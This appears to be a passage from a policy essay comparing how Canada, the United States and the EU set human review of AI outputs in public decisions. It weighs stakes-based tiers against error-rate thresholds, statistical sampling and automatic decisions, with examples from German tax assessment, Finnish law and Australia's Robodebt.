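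The Oak Ridge change is easy to defend, because a general office assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But West Midlands Police also got its invented football match from Copilot. A classification describes how an agency expects staff to use a tool, and staff can use a general assistant for something serious without anyone revising the inventory.

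### The EU's high-risk list

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. For benefits, it lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim payments.

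Article 6 also exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption can cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or carry out "a preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory work. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person such as health, finances or reliability. The supplier decides whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasons and show them to a regulator on request.

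Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the oversight must be in proportion to the risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias, though it doesn't specify how to check that they do.

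Article 26(2) also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* presents these qualifications as going beyond the GDPR's requirement of meaningful human participation. Like the British regulator's tests, Article 26(2) does not mention time, unless "support" includes it.

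The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and those are the public bodies most likely to use the technology. None of the other rules described here sets a number of reviewers for an individual output, not even memorandum M-25-21, which presumes that such face matching in public places is high-impact.

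None of these duties applies to Annex III systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament endorsed the regulation on 16 June and the Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

Public bodies may have even longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them, but that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare agency that buys an existing tool in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applied.

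### A benefit claimant's file under each system

Suppose a woman's disability benefit is up for renewal. A language model condenses her 60-page file of forms, medical letters and notes of phone calls into a one-page summary. The summary omits a letter saying that her condition varies and that she cannot leave the house on bad days. An officer reads the summary and decides whether her payments continue.

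Canada's rules clearly cover this kind of system. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists as within scope a system that summarises client information so that officers can determine eligibility. With the 95 points assumed earlier, the system is at Level III, so the officer must make the final decision, as she already does. The proposed wording would also have her review the system's "decisions or recommendations" for accuracy, but a summary is arguably neither. At Level II, the directive would not require review of her case.

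In the United States, the review requirements depend on whether the AI output is a "principal basis" for the decision. Decisions on continued eligibility are presumed to be high-impact. If the officer reads only the AI summary, her decision seems to rest on it alone. The agency could argue that she has access to the whole file and applies her own judgement. Unless the Chief AI Officer accepts this argument, the agency must follow the minimum practices, including testing the tool, training the officer and providing "suitable" oversight.

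In the EU, the supplier would probably argue that the summary is preparatory and therefore exempt. That is plausible if the officer also reads the file. If the officer doesn't, the summary will materially influence the outcome, and the exemption should fail. It should also fail if the summary includes comments on the claimant, such as that her account is inconsistent, because that looks like profiling. But the supplier has to classify the product before selling it, when it may know little about how carefully officers will read the file.

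| | Canada | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary covered? | Yes | If it is a principal basis for the decision | Probably, unless it counts as preparatory |
| Review required if so | Level III: officer decides. Level II: none for each case | "Suitable" oversight, and human review on appeal | Oversight by a trained person who can override the system |
| Officer told to compare it with the file? | No | No | No |

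Under all three systems, the officer could follow the rules and still miss the letter about bad days. Other rules, such as a national duty to consider all the evidence, may prevent this. An agency that wants protection against omissions will have to write its own instruction to check for them.

### Agencies that classify themselves

In all three systems, the organisation that wants to use or sell the AI usually decides how serious the use is. A higher classification means more work and sometimes an outside review, so the organisation has a reason to choose a lower one.

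The Canadian pay assessment shows how much the level depends on the department's answers. The department said that decisions would have "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, although the decisions concerned their pay. To explain this answer, it cited possible cost savings and faster service. It rated the effect on health as moderate because compensation agents would have less repetitive work. It described the effects of decisions as brief because staff can amend a wrong transaction, but the tool was for cases that had already waited more than a year. The department may have answered in good faith, but it mostly described the tool's benefits, when the level was supposed to reflect what could go wrong for employees.

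The scoring instructions also favour departments that know little about their systems, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian parliamentarians that departments had looked for a standard they needed to meet and that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to openparliament.ca.

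Peer review could correct a bad score, since the 2024 proposal has the experts examine the assessment as well as the system. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires it only from Level II. An employment insurance system described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* scored 30 points and was rated Level I, with no peer review. That rating may well be right, but a department that wrongly rates its system Level I also avoids the reviewers who might have noticed the mistake.

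Defenders of self-classification can fairly reply that an agency knows its own work and that a central office could not study every tool in government. The 90 uses at Veterans Affairs show that agencies do not always choose the easier label. Canadian departments must publish their assessments, and American agencies must publish summaries of their exemptions and waivers, so outsiders can challenge bad decisions. Reclassification can also correct an honest mistake. FedScoop's report does not establish why the EPA and the Energy Department changed their labels, so the timing is suggestive at most.

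Lists like those in M-25-21 and the AI Act leave less room for judgement than a questionnaire, but someone must still decide what counts as a "principal basis" or a "preparatory task". An independent body could re-score a random sample of low classifications every year, along with any system that falls just below a threshold, at little cost. This would preserve most of the savings from self-classification, and agencies would know that someone might check their classifications.

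### Outputs that never reach a tier

Some AI outputs influence serious decisions but fall outside all of these schemes. Canada's rules are the broadest here because they apply to any system that supports a decision at any stage. But the scope guide excludes research, programme evaluation, brainstorming and drafting when they do not affect individuals' rights or interests. An AI summary of 10,000 responses to a public consultation would probably be excluded, even though the regulation that ministers base on it could affect more people than years of individual benefit decisions. The guide encourages departments to follow the directive voluntarily for policy work.

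The search behind the West Ham claim would probably fall outside the American test too, because a single false entry in a police report was hardly a principal basis for advice to exclude the fans. M-25-21 recognises that risk can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, but its duties apply only when the AI output is a principal basis for one.

A supporter of matching review to the stakes can reply that this is a fault in how governments have drawn the tiers. The principle concerns the harm a mistake could do, so the stakes of a decision should determine the tier for every AI output that feeds into it, including a search result. That would be more demanding than any of the three schemes. It would also depend on staff recording where their material came from, which did not happen in Birmingham.

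### High stakes and high error rates

Ranking tools by stakes alone can also misdirect reviewers, because harm depends on how often a tool fails as well as how bad each failure is. Suppose one tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases and another once in ten, and an error by the first does ten times as much damage. If checks take equally long and catch the same share of errors, an hour spent checking the second tool prevents ten times as much harm, but a rule based only on stakes would assign that hour to the first.

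Small harms can add up. If a system wrongly withholds £20 each from 2% of a million people, 20,000 people lose £400,000 between them. Each loss looks trivial and reversible, so the system could get a low stakes rating and little review. But a few of those people will be unable to pay their rent without the £20, and the agency may not know which ones.

A scheme that sets the level of review by stakes can miss changes in the failure rate. Specialists rejected 9% of the Home Office's AI asylum summaries in the pilot and reportedly 22% in a later sample. Asylum decisions are among the most serious public decisions, so any such scheme would have placed the summaries at or near the highest level of review both times. It would not have prompted managers to add reviewers when the failure rate appeared to more than double.

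All three schemes address errors to some extent. M-25-21 requires testing and monitoring, and Canada's 2024 proposal would have departments test for accuracy and record complaints and human overrides. These measures could reveal a rising error rate, but none of the schemes ties the amount of review to the results, so an agency would have to do that itself.

The best argument for matching review to the stakes is that an agency can judge the stakes before it has any performance data. When it buys a tool, it already knows that losing a disability benefit is serious, but it needs months of checked cases to learn how often the tool fails on the agency's files, and a model update can make those figures obsolete. Until it has reliable figures, it can reasonably start by sending reviewers to the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

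## The case for matching review to the measured chance of error

An agency that has checked enough of its AI tool's outputs knows how often the tool makes mistakes and in which kinds of cases. Supporters of matching review to the measured chance of error would use this knowledge to decide, for each output, whether the harm a reviewer can expect to prevent justifies the effort of reviewing it. The stakes still matter because they determine how much harm a mistake does.

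### Chow's rule

The idea is older than modern AI. In 1970 Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, analysed when a machine should decline to classify an item and pass it on. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and 0.2 for passing the item on. If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, its average penalty is 0.3, so the machine should pass the item on. At a 10% chance of error, it should answer. The cut-off for the chance of error is the penalty for passing an item on divided by the penalty for a mistake, here 20%.

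*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. An agency only has to know whether each output is more than 80% likely to be right, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general version for any measure of loss, in which the agency passes an item on when the expected loss from accepting the output reaches the loss from passing it on.

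Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, applied the same reasoning to a public set of 47,837 IT help desk requests in eight categories. Gupta assumed that a correct automatic routing costs nothing, a human decision costs 1 and a wrong routing costs 5, which again puts the cut-off at a 20% chance of error. A simple statistical classifier misrouted 15.3% of test tickets when it handled all of them. When staff took the doubtful ones, misrouted tickets fell to 3.5% of the total. The reported costs imply that staff handled about 30% of tickets.

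Gupta also tried four small language models, each with two kinds of prompt. In seven of the eight set-ups, no ticket cleared the cut-off, so staff would have had to handle them all. This shows that those set-ups aren't ready to work alone on that task. But Gupta chose the costs for illustration, and a different cost ratio would move the cut-off.

Chow assumed that the machine's probabilities were correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when those probabilities are very inaccurate, so its usefulness depends heavily on how reliable an AI system's confidence scores are. The simple version of the rule also sets a fixed penalty for passing an item on, as if the reviewer were always right.

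### Reviewers who make mistakes

Human reviewers miss some errors and introduce others, and the rule can account for both. Let $p$ be the chance that an output is wrong, $L$ the average loss from an uncaught mistake, $c$ the cost of a review, $h$ the catch rate (written as $c$ in the earlier formula for residual error), and $f$ the false correction rate. We assume that a mistake causes the same loss whether the tool or the reviewer makes it.

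Leaving the output alone costs $pL$ on average. Reviewing it costs $c$, plus $p(1-h)L$ for errors the reviewer misses, plus $(1-p)fL$ for right outputs she spoils. Review is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{c + fL}{L(h + f)}$$

Suppose a review costs £20 and an uncaught mistake costs £2,000. If reviewers are perfect, review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 1%, as under Chow's rule. If they catch 70% of errors and introduce mistakes into 2% of correct outputs, this threshold rises to about 4.2%. If they catch only 30%, with the same 2% rate, it rises to about 9.4%. An agency that discovers its reviewers are poor should therefore send them fewer outputs until they improve, because each review is worth less.

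Raising the stakes lowers the threshold, but only to a limit. As $L$ grows, the £20 cost of review becomes negligible and the threshold approaches $f/(h+f)$, which is 2.8% for the better reviewers and 6.3% for the weaker ones. When the chance of error is below that limit, reviewers spoil more right outputs than they repair wrong ones, so review adds errors even if it is free. A bigger budget makes it worthwhile to review these safer outputs only if it pays for better reviewers.

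*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a similar limit. Its model predicted whether the Columbia River would be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon, and simulated experts took over some of the days. Handing over cases improves accuracy only if the expert is right more often than the model on those same cases. Yu and colleagues calculated that experts would break even at about 93% accuracy. In the test, the break-even point fell between 90% and 95%, so experts who were right 90% of the time made the predictions worse.

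If we treat the 9% of asylum summaries that specialists rejected in the Home Office pilot as the tool's error rate, 90 of every 1,000 summaries are wrong. Reviewers who check all 1,000, catching 70% of errors and spoiling 2% of correct summaries, would fix 63 of the 90 wrong ones but spoil 18 of the 910 correct ones. That leaves about 45 wrong, or 4.5%. If each mistake costs £2,000, the average cost per summary falls from £180 to £110, including the cost of review. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the average cost is £182, slightly more than with no review.

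A simulation of SNAP, the American food benefit, shows the effect of reviewer quality on a larger scale. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models AI that flags likely payment errors for staff to correct, and counts the jurisdictions that could reach a target. If staff corrected 60% of the real errors among the flags, 17 jurisdictions would reach it, compared with 21 if they corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the counts to 24 and 27. That review could catch errors the AI missed, but not flagged errors that staff failed to correct.

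The catch rate also depends on the cost of a review, since a reviewer with more time should find more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI drafts containing deliberate errors. The reviewer caught 32% of the faulty drafts when it could look up one item, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may perform differently, but an agency should expect more thorough checks to catch more errors, and should compare them with quick ones before it sets $c$ and $h$.

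The £20 cost of a review doesn't include the delay to other claimants who are waiting. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each review delays everything behind it in the queue, so the threshold for review rises as reviewers get busier. A welfare office with a long backlog could therefore be right to review fewer outputs than a quiet one using the same tool, although the people whose outputs it stops checking would face a higher risk of uncorrected errors because of its staffing.

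### The trade-off between review and unreviewed errors

So far each output has had the same chance of error, but in practice some are much more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose the agency has a score that lets it sort 1,000 outputs from most to least likely to be wrong. The first 100 contain 40 errors, the next 200 contain 30, the next 300 contain 15 and the last 400 contain five. The table shows the results as the agency reviews further down the list, using the better reviewers and the costs above.

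| Share reviewed | Wrong among the unreviewed | Wrong overall after review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | £180,000 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 6.3% | £128,400 |
| 30% | 2.9% | 4.6% | £97,200 |
| 60% | 1.3% | 4.1% | £93,600 |
| 100% | None left | 4.5% | £110,400 |

Reviewing 60% of the outputs leaves fewer errors than reviewing all of them, because in the safest 400, reviewers would fix three or four errors and introduce about eight new ones. The formula gives the same answer, since the first three groups have error rates above 4.2% and the last does not. With the weaker reviewers, whose threshold is 9.4%, the agency should stop after the first 300 outputs.

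The first two columns plot the error rate among unreviewed outputs against the review rate. An agency can draw this curve for any tool, and it usually falls steeply and then flattens. Chow instead plotted unreviewed errors as a share of all outputs, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of his curve equals the threshold. At a threshold of 4.2%, the next 100 outputs in line for review contain about four errors, whereas the riskiest 100 contained 40.

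Two tools with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a combined reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An agency that chose between them on accuracy alone would have had to review about a third more answers.

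These figures assume that reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly. Chatrath and colleagues note that, under this assumption, no threshold in their study could raise the whole system's accuracy above 90%, because the unreviewed answers were less than 90% accurate at every threshold they tried.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

An agency can choose a threshold by testing the tool on a held-out sample, meaning cases that weren't used to build the tool. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to do this that accounts for chance variation in the sample.

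The agency first sets the highest error rate it will accept among unreviewed outputs and chooses a short list of candidate cut-offs. People then identify the errors in the sample. For each cut-off, the agency counts the outputs that would go unreviewed and the errors among them, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It adopts the cut-off that leaves the most outputs unreviewed while keeping that bound within the limit.

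Suppose 500 outputs in the sample would skip review at one cut-off, and five of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound, calculated from the binomial distribution, is about 2.1%. If the agency is choosing among ten cut-offs, it needs a stricter bound for each, because one of them might look good by chance. This raises the bound for this cut-off to about 2.8%. An agency with a limit of 2.5% therefore can't use the cut-off when choosing among ten, although it could have if this were the only candidate.

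When no cut-off passes, Dong and Shinnou's procedure labels the target "unattainable" with that tool and score. The agency then has to review everything, find a better score or tell the public that it will accept more errors.

The guarantee covers the average error rate among unreviewed outputs, not the rate for any particular claimant or small group. The tool may do much worse for speakers of a rare language, for example. The guarantee also holds only while new cases resemble the sample. A new model, a redesigned form or a change in who applies can invalidate it, and the software may not show that this has happened.

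Even rewording a prompt may change how many outputs a fixed cut-off sends to review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had one model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic under eight set-ups, with nearly the same accuracy each time. The same score cut-off would have sent 0.9% of outputs to review under one set-up and 41% under another. Part of that gap may come from how the software extracted the scores, but an agency could make the same mistake.

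Chatrath and colleagues select a threshold on half the cases, freeze it and test it on the other half. If it fails, nobody may adjust it and retest on the same cases. A change to the model, its tools or the population requires new tests. If only the target or the cost of review has changed, the agency can recalculate from its existing records.

### How many outputs to check

Agencies also need samples to learn whether a tool still works after launch, but small samples support weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from them. If an auditor checks 300 outputs at random and finds no errors, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%, but it can't say that the rate is zero. If the rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation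 of Financial Document Recognition*, shows formally that the upper limit on risk stays above zero even when a test finds no errors.

Auditors also miss errors. If they catch 70% of them, the same clean sample of 300 files supports only an error rate below about 1.4%. If 30 of those files came from one group of claimants, the sample supports only a rate below about 10% for that group. Lonkar adds that pages from one document, or statements from one account, are not independent observations, so an agency learns much less from 300 pages taken from ten files than from 300 separate files.

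CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) introduced the British government's testing framework, Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025). The framework includes an example of a pass mark, which according to Yorke is that reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The framework states that it is not a rigid standard and that departments can adapt it.

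Suppose reviewers accept 45 of 50 outputs, or 90%. The usual 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%, so this result does not establish a true rate above the 80% mark. It narrowly passes a one-sided test, which is less strict, because a tool with a true rate of exactly 80% would do this well 4.8% of the time. With 44 acceptable outputs, it would fail. If a team tried ten tools, each with a true rate of exactly 80%, and reported the best, it would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one score of 45 or more.

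The larger problem is that 80% is far too low a mark for deciding which outputs people can skip reviewing. A tool that just meets it could be wrong a fifth of the time, nearly five times the 4.2% threshold in the earlier example. With £20 reviews and the better reviewers, leaving such outputs unchecked makes sense only if a mistake costs less than about £160. The mark might serve as a minimum for a tool whose outputs people will review anyway. In the later sample of Home Office asylum summaries, 158 of 203 passed, or 78%, slightly short of even this mark.

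Other official guidance recommends good practice without setting numbers. The ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, part of the data regulator's audit toolkit, says a test plan should state the sampling method and size, and error rates should stay within documented tolerances. *Statement 26* of Australia's AI standard says agencies should document the amount of real-world testing and calculate its statistical significance. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* warns British forces against judging a tool by its overall accuracy when the events it is meant to detect are rare. For example, if one case in 100 is dangerous, a tool that calls every case safe is 99% accurate but misses every dangerous case.

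The sample must include outputs that no score or rule flagged. An agency that audits only flagged outputs learns how often its flags are right, but it doesn't find the errors they missed, which are the ones it most needs to know about.

### Triggers that need no score

Some warning signs don't depend on the AI system's confidence at all. Ordinary software can spot them if the agency keeps the right records.

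| Trigger | What the software checks | What the reviewer opens |
|---|---|---|
| Source past its date | Whether a source has expired or has a newer version | The current version |
| Changed rule | Whether a rule changed after the tool produced the output | The new rule and the case file |
| Missing document | Whether the tool received every document listed on the file | The missing document |
| Unusual case | Whether the case resembles those in the test sample | The whole file |

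A confidence score is little help in finding outdated outputs, because a model can summarise an old policy note perfectly. To catch them, the agency has to store each output with the version and date of every source it used. Then, when officials replace a country policy note, the software can find every undecided asylum claim with an answer drawn from the old one. If the new note changes the result in a third of cases, each unchecked answer has roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong, which is far above any threshold in the examples here.

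A similar check could cover claims with no source, such as the one about the West Ham match. A system that required a source for each factual claim would have stopped that sentence, but only if staff had entered it into the system.

A model can also flag what it lacks to decide a case. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let models that screen online content answer that the evidence is insufficient or that the guidelines don't settle the case. Their design sends cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and uses the unsettled ones to improve the guidelines. A benefits office could likewise put claims with a missing letter in one queue and claims involving an ambiguous regulation in another. This relies on the model detecting the gap, though, so if there is a list of the documents on file, checking against it is safer.

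To handle unusual cases, Yu and colleagues measured how far each new day's conditions were from those in the training data and raised the estimated risk for days that were too far away. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, this check flagged every case. Reviewing everything gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only with perfect reviewers and no limit on their time, and an agency with a backlog would have neither. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the check can't detect a change in the right answer when the cases look the same as before. A new eligibility rule causes this kind of change, so an agency needs the date and rule triggers as well.

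### Who decides what a mistake costs

The formula needs a value for $L$, and there is no obvious figure for a wrongly refused asylum claim. The person refused may face detention or death, while the department that sets the threshold pays for the review and suffers little from a mistake.

Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the content-screening company Zefr, estimated the cost of an undetected error from the revenue the company would lose when customers left. On that basis, a human review cost about 64% as much as a mistake, so under Chow's rule a reviewer would look only at outputs more likely to be wrong than right. The estimate counts harm to people who saw the content, or whose posts were wrongly removed, only if that harm drives customers away.

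A government department could easily do the same. Suppose a tool recommended asylum decisions, which the Home Office's summary tool does not do. If losing an appeal cost the department £2,000 and one in five wrongly refused people appealed and won, the department would expect to lose £400 per wrong refusal. That would put the threshold at 9.7% even with the better reviewers. By this calculation, a tool that was wrong 9% of the time would need no review. The calculation would ignore any harm to the four in five wrongly refused people who never won an appeal.

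Supporters reply that every review policy puts a price on mistakes, even if it doesn't state one. If an agency with the same reviewers checks only outputs with more than a 10% chance of error, it is acting as if a mistake costs about £385. Stating the figure lets other people object to it.

They can also argue that the exact cost assigned to a mistake matters less as the stakes rise. With the better reviewers, the threshold is 2.9% if a mistake costs £20,000 and 2.8% if it costs £2 million. Both costs justify much more review than £400 does, even if nobody can agree on how to price persecution.

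That argument works only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and in asylum cases they don't. If a wrongful refusal costs £200,000 and a wrongful grant £20,000, reviewing a recommended refusal is worthwhile once the chance of error passes 0.3%, because correcting a wrongful refusal prevents much more harm than overturning a right one causes. For a recommended grant the threshold is 22%, since a careless reviewer could turn a right grant into a wrongful refusal. Yu and colleagues built the same asymmetry into their river study, which set the loss from a missed warm day at 100, from a false alarm at 3 and from a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, their thresholds were 1% for days the model classified as safe and 33% for days it classified as dangerous.

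The thresholds therefore depend more on how serious one mistake is relative to the other than on how serious either is alone, and that comparison is a political judgement. A minister who wants fewer grants could reverse it without changing the software. The analysts who run the tool have no special authority to make it just because they are skilled in statistics.

An agency can set a limit instead of assigning a value to each kind of mistake. Chatrath and colleagues fix a required reliability and look for the cheapest review policy that meets it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes separate caps on the share of positive and negative cases that a classifier declines to classify. A reliability target protects claimants better, because a cap on review limits the agency's spending but not the error rate. But somebody still has to choose the target,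 and demanding 99% reliability on refusals and 95% on grants still ranks wrong refusals as worse than wrong grants.

Lonkar would have organisations set their tolerances before anyone sees the test results, so that they can't choose limits they already know the tool passes. For public decisions, a body that doesn't pay for the reviewers should also have a say in the figures. Parliament or a regulator could set the ratio for each kind of decision, and the department could then measure its tool's errors and its reviewers' catch rates. If the department published that it valued a wrongful refusal at £400, a claimant could challenge that figure. She would have much less to go on if the department said only that staff check risky outputs.

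## The case for deciding automatically and correcting mistakes afterwards

A tax office that receives millions of similar returns can have an official check each one before it issues a bill, or let software settle the simple ones and correct mistakes afterwards. Defenders of automatic decisions argue that checking every simple case delays everyone to protect a few, takes staff away from hard cases and may introduce new errors. They would test the system before launch, audit a sample of its decisions and give people a quick way to object.

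Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit of £100 a week. Having officials check each application would catch every mistake but add three weeks to each decision, or 30,000 weeks of waiting in total. Software would decide at once but wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, or 100 people. If all 100 object and win within ten weeks, they wait at most 1,000 weeks in total. But if only ten object and the other 90 go without the benefit for a year, those 90 lose £5,200 each, whereas people who wait for an official still get all their money if the agency backdates it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many of the wrongly refused get a correction.

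Staff shortages make automatic decisions more attractive. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". The department's workforce had fallen from 110,384 to 90,078 by mid-June 2025 (Clayton, 2025, *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed*).

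Rojas was speaking about IT and security work, not about farm loans or food benefits. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only where an agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and monitored them continuously. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's argument was about what his department can afford, and it doesn't show whether the department could undo an agent's mistakes. An administrator can quickly restore access for a user the agent wrongly blocked, but nobody can retrieve data once it has leaked.

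The German union ver.di objected to this kind of reasoning when Germany was preparing to automate tax assessments. It said the states had caused the shortage of tax officials by deliberately hiring too few, and complained that the government had not considered hiring enough. But money may not be the only obstacle to hiring, since German tax offices had about 6,900 unfilled posts in 2024, according to the federal government's answer to MPs in *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

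### German tax assessments

Since January 2017, section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code has let tax offices issue an assessment without any official looking at the case, unless the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. Taxpayers can give that reason themselves, because the return must include a field for anything they think a person should consider.

Risk management software decides which returns need an official. Under section 88(5), tax offices that use it must at least:

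- select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine fully;
- have officials review the cases that the software picks out;
- let officials choose further cases themselves;
- check regularly that the software is meeting its objectives.

The random selection matters most for correcting mistakes, because it is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on the software flagging a case or an official suspecting a problem. The law does not define a "sufficient number". It also bars tax offices from publishing details of the software if this could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation. A taxpayer who knew exactly what triggered a check could avoid it. But the German judges' association, DRB (2015), objected that this secrecy puts the system largely beyond the control of parliament and the courts.

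Tax offices have been slow to use this power. Software settled 12.9% of income tax cases without an official in 2022 and 16.7% in 2024, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. In Baden-Württemberg the share reached 18% in 2025. An opposition motion there quoted the state's finance minister as saying that AI systems processed those returns. His ministry replied, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), that the automated cases involved no AI, and cited sections 88(5) and 155(4) as the current legal basis.

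Automation may have shortened processing times in Baden-Württemberg, but probably by less than the full drop recorded there. The average income tax case took 63 days in 2023 and 50 in 2024, while the automated share rose from 12.88% to 15.93%, according to the Ministerium für Finanzen Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). Even cutting the extra automated cases from 63 days to zero would have lowered the average by only about two days. Some of the remaining drop may have come from staff whom automation freed to work on other returns.

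German taxpayers are also fairly safe when software accepts the figures they declared, because any mistake is then more likely to cost the treasury money than to cost them. They are less safe when the tax office replaces their figures with data from an employer or insurer. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) explains that the office does not normally have to hear from the taxpayer before doing this. The taxpayer has to notice the difference and object.

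### Finland's limit on automatic decisions

Finland's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), in force since 1 May 2023, allows authorities across public administration to decide a matter automatically, but only if nothing in it requires case-by-case discretion or an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the law.

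In *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*, Vainio and Helin (2023), two officials who presented the reform, gave examples of such discretion, including assessing someone's personal situation and weighing extra information in an application. They said the requirement in practice rules out AI that learns from data. The transport agency Traficom accordingly uses no learning AI in its automatic decisions and passes anything that needs individual assessment to an official. In *Automated decision-making*, the pension insurer Varma lists old-age pensions among the decisions it automates.

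Finland's law gives everyone who receives an automatic decision the right to request a free review, which a person must decide, unless the decision grants what they asked for. The decision must also include a notice that software made it. These rights resemble Britain's newer safeguards, but Finland's law also limits which decisions software can make.

Finland's tax and customs authorities are exceptions, since they work partly under their own rules. Finnish Customs uses automatic decisions for some review requests, so a person who objects to one automatic decision may receive another. Customs does not automate sanctions. The law also does not cover processes in which a person makes the final decision. It would not stop a Finnish agency from giving an official a language model's summary of a file, although the agency could not let the model refuse a benefit.

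The agency's other duties make later correction easier. According to Vainio and Helin, it must write its processing rules in ordinary language, and a named approver checks that they are lawful. It must monitor the quality of decisions after launch, for example with random checks, and fix faults without delay. For at least five years it must be able to show which rules decided each case. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the agency can find everyone the rule affected without waiting for complaints.

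### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services started a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

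An annual income figure suits an annual tax bill, but Australian benefits depended on income in each fortnight. A student might earn nothing for six months while on benefits, then work for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 each. Averaging her A$13,000 over the year gives A$500 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. The software would treat the A$500 in each of those 13 fortnights as hidden income and calculate that she owed money.

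The department had removed the check that would have exposed this. Officials used to investigate discrepancies themselves and could demand records from employers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) describes how the new process moved that work to the people the department suspected of owing money. Some had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

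In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court put the invalid debts at at least A$1.763 billion, supposedly owed by about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. An ordinary error rate does not describe this failure, because averaging alone could not legally establish a debt. Every debt based only on averaging was therefore invalid, although some people may have owed something on a proper calculation.

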